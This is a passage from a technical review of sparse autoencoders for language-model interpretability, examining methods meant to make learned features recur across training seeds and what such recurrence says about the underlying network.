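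Their method forces every inner product to equal 1. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i .$$

If the atom is (1, 0) and the free vector is (0.2, 0.5), the formula adds 0.8 to the first entry and gives (1, 0.5). The part perpendicular to the atom stays free. Without biases, a feature then responds to $z$ times its own atom with exactly $z$. This is one of the two conditions for an exact round trip in Song and colleagues' theorem. The formula does not enforce the other condition, that a feature must not respond to other atoms.

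The constraint removes some traps. In start A of the earlier example, the second unit had the encoder row (−0.1, −0.1) and never fired. If its atom is (0.6, 0.8), the formula changes the row to (0.58, 0.81), and under plain ReLU the unit now fires on both inputs. But if its atom is (−0.6, −0.8), the row becomes (−0.62, −0.79) and the unit still never fires.

Ties survive this constraint. In the four-unit dictionary with atoms along (±0.71, ±0.71), every encoder row equals its unit-length atom, so the inner product of each row with its atom is already 1 and stays 1 when the dictionary rotates. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improved stability to removing a rotational degree of freedom, but the constraint fixes only one number per feature and permits this rotation.

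The stability test used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Aligned runs from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary runs. However, the method also reduced the number of dead features in this set-up, which would have raised the average similarity even if the live features agreed no better. The standard training run was also only 50 million tokens long, so faster training could account for part of the gap.

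The method does not seem to worsen reconstruction. Aligned ReLU SAEs preserved more of the language model's predictive performance at all four sparsity penalties. Full weight tying, which makes each encoder row equal to its atom, also reduced dead features but worsened reconstruction, so it is useful to let each encoder row vary in directions perpendicular to its atom.

### Penalizing large weights

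*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the weights to the usual loss. The L2 version is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\big),$$

where the last two terms add up the squares of all entries. If the decoder columns have unit length, their term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder.

The encoder penalty breaks ties between solutions with equal loss. In start B, changing an encoder entry from −0.1 to −5 did not change the loss, but the penalty pulls such an entry to zero. In the four-unit example, the penalty is 4 for the turned dictionary, 2 for the two true atoms with the other units switched off, and 1 for a dictionary that contains each true atom twice with halved encoder rows. All three reconstruct the two inputs exactly. The penalty therefore favours the true directions here,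 but it also favours duplicates. Duplicates are a disadvantage in a TopK SAE because each one takes up an active slot.

On a version of Pythia-70M, the paper trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features from three seeds. With the L2 penalty, the share of live features whose encoder and decoder both matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still alive with the penalty at $k = 40$, so 35% is about 600 features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of matched features therefore increased by closer to twofold, while the percentage increased more than tenfold.

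The baseline was also weak. Without the penalty, the average similarity to the nearest atom in another run was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.2 by chance, and fewer than 10% of the decoder vectors had a match above 0.7. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, well over half of the features were stable after a billion tokens. The penalty may therefore mostly compensate for unfinished training, since it shrinks what remains of the random starting weights.

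Alternatively, the penalty may merely select a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would probably learn largely the same ones, according to the paper, which leaves the comparison to future work.

Its evidence that the penalty improves steering is weaker than it first appears. The experiment added atoms to Pythia's activations during text generation, and a language model judged whether the text had changed in the expected way. This succeeded in 13.0% of samples with the penalty and 6.3% without. But only 185 of 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE had a valid explanation, compared with all 300 from the unpenalized SAE, and the analysis left out the remaining 115. Counting those as failures lowers the rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

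### Signed activations, an isometry penalty and a multistep encoder

Nelson and colleagues derived three changes to the TopK SAE from identifiability theory and called the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). The first change keeps the $k$ responses with the largest absolute values, including their signs, so one atom can replace a pair of opposite atoms.

The second change is a penalty that pushes atoms that respond to the same input toward right angles. For unit-length atoms, it equals

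$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \neq j}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

where $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest absolute responses to the input. Training estimates this sum with one random vector per input, which adds almost no cost.

The third change replaces the single encoding step with five:

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(M z^{(t-1)} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0,$$

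where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule and $M$ is an extra learned matrix. Suppose $b = 0$, $W_{\text{enc}} = D^\top$ and $M = I - D^\top D$. The expression in brackets is then $z + D^\top(x - Dz)$, so each step compares the current reconstruction with the input and adjusts the code to reduce the difference. This can correct the cross-talk that a single multiplication leaves in.

Nelson and colleagues added the changes one at a time and trained each version from several seeds. Active-set overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) introduced earlier.

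| SAE | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: active-set overlap | Pythia-160M: atom similarity | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: active-set overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| Signed activations | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| Signed, with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| Signed, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

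On Pythia-160M, signed activations alone gave the best agreement. The increase in overlap means that two runs share about 31 of the 40 active features per input instead of 23. The error rose by about 7%. Adding the isometry penalty reduced the overlap on Pythia but increased it on DINOv2, where signed activations had made almost no difference.

On synthetic inputs built from 4,096 random atoms, the multistep encoder brought the overlap close to 1. The overlap was 0.113 for TopK, 0.487 with signed activations and 0.997 with all three changes. The first increase is weak evidence about language models, because about half of the true coefficients were negative, as in Song and colleagues' synthetic test. The second is more informative, because the dictionaries already had an average similarity of 0.93 before it, so the single-step encoder was limiting the overlap between codes.

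On real activations, the same encoder gave the lowest error but the worst agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimization problem. Another possible reason is that many codes fit real activations about equally well, and a simple encoder can produce fewer of them. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a classical sparse-coding solver, the codes from different runs agreed less than the SAEs' own codes did, for all four versions and both models.

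Neither signed activations nor the isometry penalty rules out a wrong dictionary. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), as before, and two units can be active, the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstruct both inputs exactly with signed coefficients. Their isometry penalty is zero because they are orthogonal. Signed activations even make it easier for this rotated dictionary to match the true one, since it now needs two atoms instead of four.

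The changes also lowered scores on a benchmark that tests whether setting a few features to zero removes an unwanted association from a classifier. The TopK SAE scored 0.381, the signed version 0.330 and the full iSAE 0.293. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test favours TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" only when activations cannot be negative. The multistep encoder lengthened training from about four hours to five.

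### Anchoring features to known directions

Tang and colleagues propose fixing part of the dictionary in advance. Given $r$ known directions $t_1, \dots, t_r$, their method, called feature anchoring, adds

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{r} \big(\|w_i - t_i\|^2 + \|d_i - t_i\|^2\big)$$

to the loss, which pulls the first $r$ encoder rows and atoms toward those directions.

Anchoring 100 of the 1,000 true features in a synthetic dataset raised recovery of the other 900 from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. The improvement shrank or vanished in easier settings, such as $k = 32$, where TopK SAEs needed no anchors. A separate table in the paper lists 100% recovery for an anchored ReLU SAE whose best matches have an average similarity of only 0.44, which is impossible at the stated threshold of 0.95.

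The true features of a real network are unknown, so they cannot serve as anchors. For image embeddings from the vision-language model CLIP, Tang and colleagues instead used the average embedding of each of 30 image classes. Anchoring raised the average best match between a TopK SAE's learned features and class averages from 0.52 to 0.85. This result may be partly an artefact, because the formula for the anchors does not subtract the overall mean. If class averages share a large common component, an atom anchored to one class will also resemble many others. Centering the embeddings first would show how much of the improvement remains.

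These experiments measure recovery of given directions, not agreement between seeds. Anchors would make the anchored features agree across seeds almost by construction, as shared centroids did for archetypal SAEs, but the other features could still vary. For example, if one atom is fixed at (1, 0), the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) can still reconstruct (0, 1) together, as long as their encoder rows don't respond to (1, 0).

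### Giving the features an order

Another idea is to make the order of features matter, since an ordinary SAE computes the same function in any order. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) trained autoencoders while randomly cutting off the last units, so that the first units had to reconstruct the input alone. They proved that, for a simple autoencoder, this method recovers exactly the principal components, in order.

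Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply the idea to TopK SAEs. With $z$ as the TopK code, their loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p_\ell \,\Big\| x - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i d_i \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the weight given to reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this for only a handful of prefix lengths, so features within a group can still trade places.

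Wang and colleagues state a theorem that every global minimum of this loss is the true dictionary, sorted by frequency, if the spark condition holds. A small example contradicts it. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), equally common and never active together, with $k = 1$ and $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$. With both atoms, the true dictionary reconstructs both inputs perfectly, but the first atom alone misses the second input completely, so the weighted loss is 0.5. If the first atom instead points halfway between the two, at (0.89, 0.45), and is used for both inputs, each input has a squared error of 0.2 at either prefix length, so the loss is only 0.4. The proof assumes that removing an unused last atom would lower the loss, which is not true here.

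The ordered loss can be lower for a dictionary with one mixed atom and one dead atom than for the true dictionary, because an early atom can reduce the loss by including the component it shares with later atoms. Orthogonal atoms share no component, so this reduction is not available when the true atoms are orthogonal.

In practice, ordering helped on one synthetic dataset with 100 true features in 80 dimensions. The averages are over ten seeds:

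| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true dictionary | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The ordinary SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, so they must have shared some of their errors. Agreement between runs would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well they had recovered the dictionary. The ordinary loss also allows the solution that the ordered SAEs found, so the ordinary SAEs had stopped at worse ones. The ordered SAEs' better result may be partly due to a training schedule that froze the features one after another once the early ones had converged. On a second synthetic dataset, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the baselines and reconstructed worse.

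On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs of 4,096 features with Matryoshka SAEs, using nine seeds. The ordered SAEs put their features in a more consistent order, and their early features were more stable, but their dictionaries as a whole were less stable. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs' advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random groups ended after about 128 features. The ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction, and their extra prefixes increased the computation needed for training.

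The late features probably do worse because they take part only in the longest prefixes and so receive little gradient. In an experiment that supports this, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text collections. The order of the features matched almost perfectly, and the average similarity across the dictionary reached 0.8. The researchers suspect that the late features had hardly moved from their shared starting values. Ordering may therefore make the early features less dependent on the initialization and the late ones more dependent on it.

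### Combining several runs

Some methods use the differences between training runs. In 2024, Marks, Paren and colleagues proposed mutual feature regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. The reasoning is that a feature found by several runs is more likely to be real. Brzozowski and Chung describe the method as training two SAEs with a similarity penalty, which doubles the training required. But because the penalty encourages agreement, agreement between those runs is not independent evidence that a feature is real. A fair test would be to train two such groups separately and compare a dictionary from each.

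Martin-Linares and Ling's 2025 distillation method uses successive training runs. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, it keeps the features that contribute most to the language model's predictions and freezes their encoder directions for the next run. A core of 197 features out of 65,000 persisted. Because their directions were frozen, this shows that they remained important, but not that new runs rediscovered them.

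Ensembles keep features from every run. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two versions that Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed in 2025, naive bagging and boosting. Bagging joins the dictionaries of independently initialized SAEs, and boosting, in general, trains each new model on the errors of the previous ones. Bagging reduces the chance of missing a feature, but mainly for features that recur fairly often. Five runs will all miss a feature that appears in 60% of runs only 1% of the time, but they will all miss one that appears in 5% of runs 77% of the time. The combined dictionary also grows with every run and contains many near-duplicate features.

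Gerasimov and colleagues remove the copies and keep the dictionary at its original size:

1. Go through the features of several SAEs and add each one to a pool unless the pool already contains an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Estimate how often each pooled feature recurs across those SAEs.
3. Use the 16,384 most frequently recurring features to initialize a new SAE.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

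The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. An SAE initialized from the least recurrent features instead reconstructed worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

Pooling cannot fill the dictionary with features that recur in nearly every run. An SAE in the main GPT-2 experiment has about 8,500 such features, and they are mostly the same ones in each run. The rest of the pooled dictionary consists of features that recur less often, in one case in as few as 30% of runs. During the brief training, some features moved toward directions that recur even less often. The pooled dictionary therefore does not quite minimize the reconstruction loss, which can be lowered by moving some features toward less reproducible directions.

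Pooling takes several times as much compute as training one SAE, since each source SAE needs a full run. On downstream tests, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher on automatic interpretability (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two tests that remove concepts by setting features to zero. The 96 available SAEs would be enough for a stricter test of stability, which would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

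### Whether stability costs reconstruction

| Method | Effect on the possible solutions | Agreement between separate runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | removes some dead-feature traps, leaves ties | higher on Gemma-2-2B | none apparent in reconstruction |
| Weight penalty | breaks some ties, shrinks the dictionary | higher among live features | about 90% of features die |
| Signed activations | merge opposite atoms, leave other ties | higher on Pythia-160M, little change on DINOv2 | 7–8% more error |
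| Isometry penalty | prefers orthogonal atoms | lower on Pythia-160M, higher on DINOv2 | about 1% more error |
| Multistep encoder | finds better codes for a given dictionary | near perfect on synthetic data, lower on real activations | longer training, but less error |
| Feature anchoring | fixes chosen atoms, leaves the rest free | not measured | requires known directions |
| Ordered features | prefer one order, sometimes a wrong dictionary | higher for early features only | slightly more error, more computation |
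| Pooled dictionary | selects features that recur | fewer unstable features | several full training runs |

On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compared pooling with the SAE types discussed earlier and with a loss that gives more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little:

$$(x - \hat{x})^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha} (x - \hat{x}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary squared error. They had reasoned that unstable features might lie in directions that the ordinary loss neglects. Raising $\alpha$ did reduce instability, but explained variance fell substantially.

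Only pooling achieved low instability with high explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this result does not show a single run could do the same. Among the single-run methods, aligned training is the most promising because it improved both agreement and reconstruction. Comparing only live features after a billion tokens or more would show whether its advantage in agreement lasts.

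## What recurrence across seeds says about the model

The methods in the previous section treat recurrence as a goal, which makes sense only if recurrence is evidence about the network. Even if every run finds a feature, it may not come from the network, and a feature that only one run finds is not necessarily an artifact of that run.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An SAE cannot find learned concepts in a network with random weights, so such a network is a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies they redrew every weight matrix, keeping the mean and variance of the trained one. In others they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens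 at the input) and randomized the rest. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate that feature.

On the larger models, explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. But the scoring can detect meaningless features. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

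One possible reason is that a random network preserves sparse structure already present in its input. If the input is $x = Dz$ plus some noise $n$, with a sparse code $z$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + Wn .$$

The dictionary has changed but the code has not. A transformer is more than a single matrix, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear networks also seemed to preserve such structure or even strengthen it. The sparsity comes from the text, since each position holds just one of many possible tokens. Consistent with this account, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

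Recurrence across seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one much better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs the same way on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but explanations could still score highly. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything. Most of the recurrence on the trained GPT-2 must depend on its trained weights, because the SAE's design and settings did not produce it on the random network.

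It is less clear why token features fail to recur in a random network. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so an SAE has to group many of the tokens, and random embeddings provide no basis for any particular grouping. In a trained network, related tokens have similar embeddings, so separate runs may form the same groups. If so, some recurring features reflect little more than similarities between words at the input. Testing recurrence on the copies that keep their trained embeddings would show how many do.

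### What the training text contributes

Runs that differ only in seed train on the same text, and that text affects which features they find. In an informal comparison of SAEs on GPT-2, about 55% of features had a match when only the seed changed, but only 6% to 29% did between SAEs trained on different text collections. The lowest figure involved a collection of simple stories. An SAE trained on text without legal citations can't learn a feature for them, even if the network represents them. A feature that depends on the training text can therefore still come from the network, and its absence from another dictionary is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

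Recurrence also depends on how often a concept appears in the text. Song and colleagues divided the true features of a synthetic dataset into groups of unequal frequency and found that an SAE too small to represent them all gave more units to the common groups. The number of units a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. A concept can therefore fail to recur because it is rare in the SAE's training text, however important it is to the network.

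Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that seed dependence arises when the SAE's training text is unlike what the model has learned to produce. They had each model generate text for SAE training without a prompt. For each model and text collection, they trained two TopK SAEs from different seeds and counted the atoms whose similarity to their match in the other SAE was at least 0.7.

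Compared with collections of instructions and answers, the models' own text had a mixed advantage. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features recurred with the model's own text, versus 13% to 22% with three instruction collections. On Pythia-1.4B, the own text was clearly better than only one of the three, and its lead over the best one amounted to about ten features. It had no general advantage over ordinary web text:

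| Model | Learning rate | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0002 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0002 | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0003 | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0001 | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00006 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues write that each model's own text scored below both web collections, but GPT-2's scored slightly above FineWeb. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

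The differences between models are much larger, and they track the learning rate. Including the Pythia models, every pair of SAEs trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 or less shared under 30% of its features, and every pair trained at 0.0002 or more shared over 38%. The runs were short, at 100 to 150 million tokens, so the SAEs with low rates may have stayed closer to their random starts. The larger models mostly had the lower rates, so these results are poor evidence that bigger models have less reproducible features.

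The text collections also ranked differently by recurrence than by another test. Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' output for tasks such as judging grammaticality, and the SAEs trained on the models' own text did best in 12 of 18 comparisons.

### Biases that every run shares

A shared initialization can make features recur across runs, as it did with archetypal SAEs. Separate seeds remove that problem, but the runs still share a loss function, which can lead them all to the same misleading solution.

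*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes along six orthogonal directions, where every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE can reconstruct a blue square from a "blue" atom and a "square" atom, each with activation 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If it has nine units, it can instead learn one atom per combination. A unit-length "blue square" atom needs an activation of only 1.41, so the penalty is lower with the nine combinations. These combination features could therefore recur perfectly across many seeds even though the network, by assumption, has no separate direction for blue squares.

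Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into simpler parts). Agreement between seeds is evidence only about uniqueness. In their own SAEs on GPT-2, 94% of features had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size, so the features depended only slightly on the seed. Their argument against canonical features is based on what happens when the SAE's size changes.

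The first experiment, called stitching, adds features from one SAE to another and measures the reconstruction error. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 without a match in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller SAE usually lowered the error, by almost 10% when all were added, so the smaller SAE had missed the information they represent. Adding features that did have a match usually raised the error, because the stitched SAE then represented the same thing twice.

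This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a canonical set could still exist and be too large for them. The second experiment challenges the idea of a canonical set more seriously. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each atom from about four of 2,304 directions. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, German and words starting with E, among others. The directions resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones represent separately.

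The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, which is well above chance but leaves almost half unexplained. Four directions from a random dictionary of this size would capture only about 8% of a random vector. Even a network that represents Einstein as a single concept might place him near other scientists and famous people, so the decomposition doesn't prove that the network builds the concept from these parts.

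### Features that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose scored explanations for all the features of two SAEs on Pythia-160M. Features shared by more runs had better explanations on average, but many found in only one run also scored highly. One of these single-run features responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show this contrast, so the size of the gap is not typical.

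Given the results on random networks, a high score alone can't establish that such a feature comes from anything the network learned. A feature that depends on context is better evidence, since the random networks mostly yielded features for single tokens. The citation feature seems to depend on context, but a feature for the abbreviation alone might score nearly as well if the abbreviation was rare in the other test passages.

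Across Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, about 100,000 atoms had no match in any other run, three times as many as one dictionary holds. Some may be half-trained or meaningless. The rest could be legitimate without the runs contradicting each other, for either of two reasons. The layer may represent far more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run learns a different selection. Or the runs may describe the same subspaces with different atoms, as in the account by Gerasimov and colleagues. Bhalla and colleagues describe another case of different but compatible descriptions, in which a dictionary can represent a curved concept with either a few atoms that span it or many local ones.

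Stitching could help tell these possibilities apart if researchers applied it to SAEs of the same size from different seeds. Adding an atom from run A to run B should lower B's error if B lacks the concept that the atom represents, and raise it if B already covers that part of the activations. In the earlier example of a plane with two sets of three atoms, run B already reproduces the point (1, 0) exactly. Adding run A's atom at 0° changes the output to (2, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

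But a rise in error is ambiguous, because a meaningless atom would also raise it. The next step is to exchange whole groups of related atoms, as Leask and colleagues did for features that matched across sizes. In the plane, replacing all three of B's atoms with A's leaves the error at zero, so the two sets are interchangeable, whereas a set of meaningless atoms would raise the error.

### Whether there is a right set of features

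Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. This view fits easily with unmatched features, different atoms for one subspace and the effects of dictionary size. It is harder to reconcile with the features that appear in nearly all of 96 runs and with the collapse of recurrence on a random network. The view could still be right if some divisions fit the activations much better than others, but then the choice of features is far from arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose also suggest that SAEs diverge as scale increases. Later results on Gemma-2-2B are evidence against that as a general rule, since its SAEs were at least as stable as GPT-2's in most settings.

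High recurrence across seeds doesn't count against the position of Leask and colleagues. Even if every run of a given size found the same features, a larger SAE could find different ones, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Evidence that larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones would count against their position, and the theory by Peng and colleagues predicts that pattern under its assumptions. The two accounts differ on how many of the new features in a large dictionary are combinations of old ones.

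Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency a priority. If features change from run to run, researchers have to reinterpret them after each retraining, and any circuit built from them is suspect. They accept that exploratory work can use a single run, but think claims about causes or safety need measurements showing that the features are stable. They also respond to the view that features are merely useful, arguing that a useful decomposition is worth more when its parts are stable. This is a good argument, and Paulo and Belrose could accept it without giving up their view.

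More agreement between runs does not always mean a better dictionary. The colour and shape example shows how every run could agree on the wrong features. In Song and colleagues' own synthetic test, SAEs with spare units matched the true features much better than they matched each other, so choosing SAEs by agreement could mean rejecting good ones.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for uses such as steering and oversight. They argue that if runs agree poorly with each other, their recovery of any true dictionary must also be poor. This argument is sound for SAEs with exactly one unit per true feature, because two dictionaries close to the truth must be close to each other. It fails when an SAE has too many units, as in the test just mentioned, or too few. Two small dictionaries could each contain only true features and still have none in common. Nelson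 and colleagues also require the codes to agree, which is stricter than what the other positions require. Their requirement rules out some bad SAEs, but they don't claim that meeting it proves the features true.

### What intervention can add

Matching compares two descriptions of the same activations, so it can't show whether the rest of the network uses what they describe. Suppose activations have two coordinates that are never active together, and the later layers use only the first. Every run may recover both atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the network doesn't use the second. Only an intervention can reveal this, such as removing the second atom and finding that the output doesn't change.

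If intervening on an atom changes the network's output, the atom overlaps with something the network uses, but it may not be the right unit. For example, the rotated atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstruct the input (2, 0) with an activation of 1.41 each. Removing either one lowers the first coordinate from 2 to 1, so both atoms affect the output, although neither is the direction that the later layers use.

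Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem on real models. They trained SAEs whose atoms or encoder vectors had to stay at or near their random starting values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The constrained SAEs scored 0.73 on a benchmark of precise, targeted edits to a model's behaviour, against 0.72 for the ordinary ones, and 0.87 against 0.90 on explanation quality. Two SAEs with separately drawn, fixed decoders would share almost no features, so an SAE may do well on such benchmarks without learning reproducible directions.

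Comparing interventions across runs is more demanding. In Li's ablation test, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, meaning that both features had nearly the same effect on a vision model's output. No pair passed when the second SAE had random atoms, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The random-atom control provides limited evidence because the best match among 6,144 random atoms in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. The error at the layer itself is therefore at least 0.98 however well the activations agree, while the test allows only 0.25 at the output. The pass rates for trained SAEs cover every sampled feature, including those with no close counterpart in the other run, so a failure may only confirm a mismatch already visible in the cosine similarities. Interventions are more informative where the directions agree. At layer 6 of DINOv2,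 about 40% of the pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 still failed, although stricter thresholds on these similarities predicted most outcomes correctly.

Even when a pair passes, that doesn't establish what the feature does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. They give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when one brain region is briefly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing impaired singing partly by disturbing other circuits. Similarly, later components in a language model sometimes compensate for an ablated attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

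They also suggest looking for the level at which an explanation stays the same across runs. For features without a match, that level may be a group of atoms. Li's method allows for this by choosing up to eight features from the second SAE that together best reproduce the first feature's contribution, then removing them all at once. On a language model, the same test could be applied to the unstable features that lie in a subspace shared by two runs. If removing either run's group changed the model's output in the same way, both runs would support the same explanation of what the network does there, even with no atom in common.
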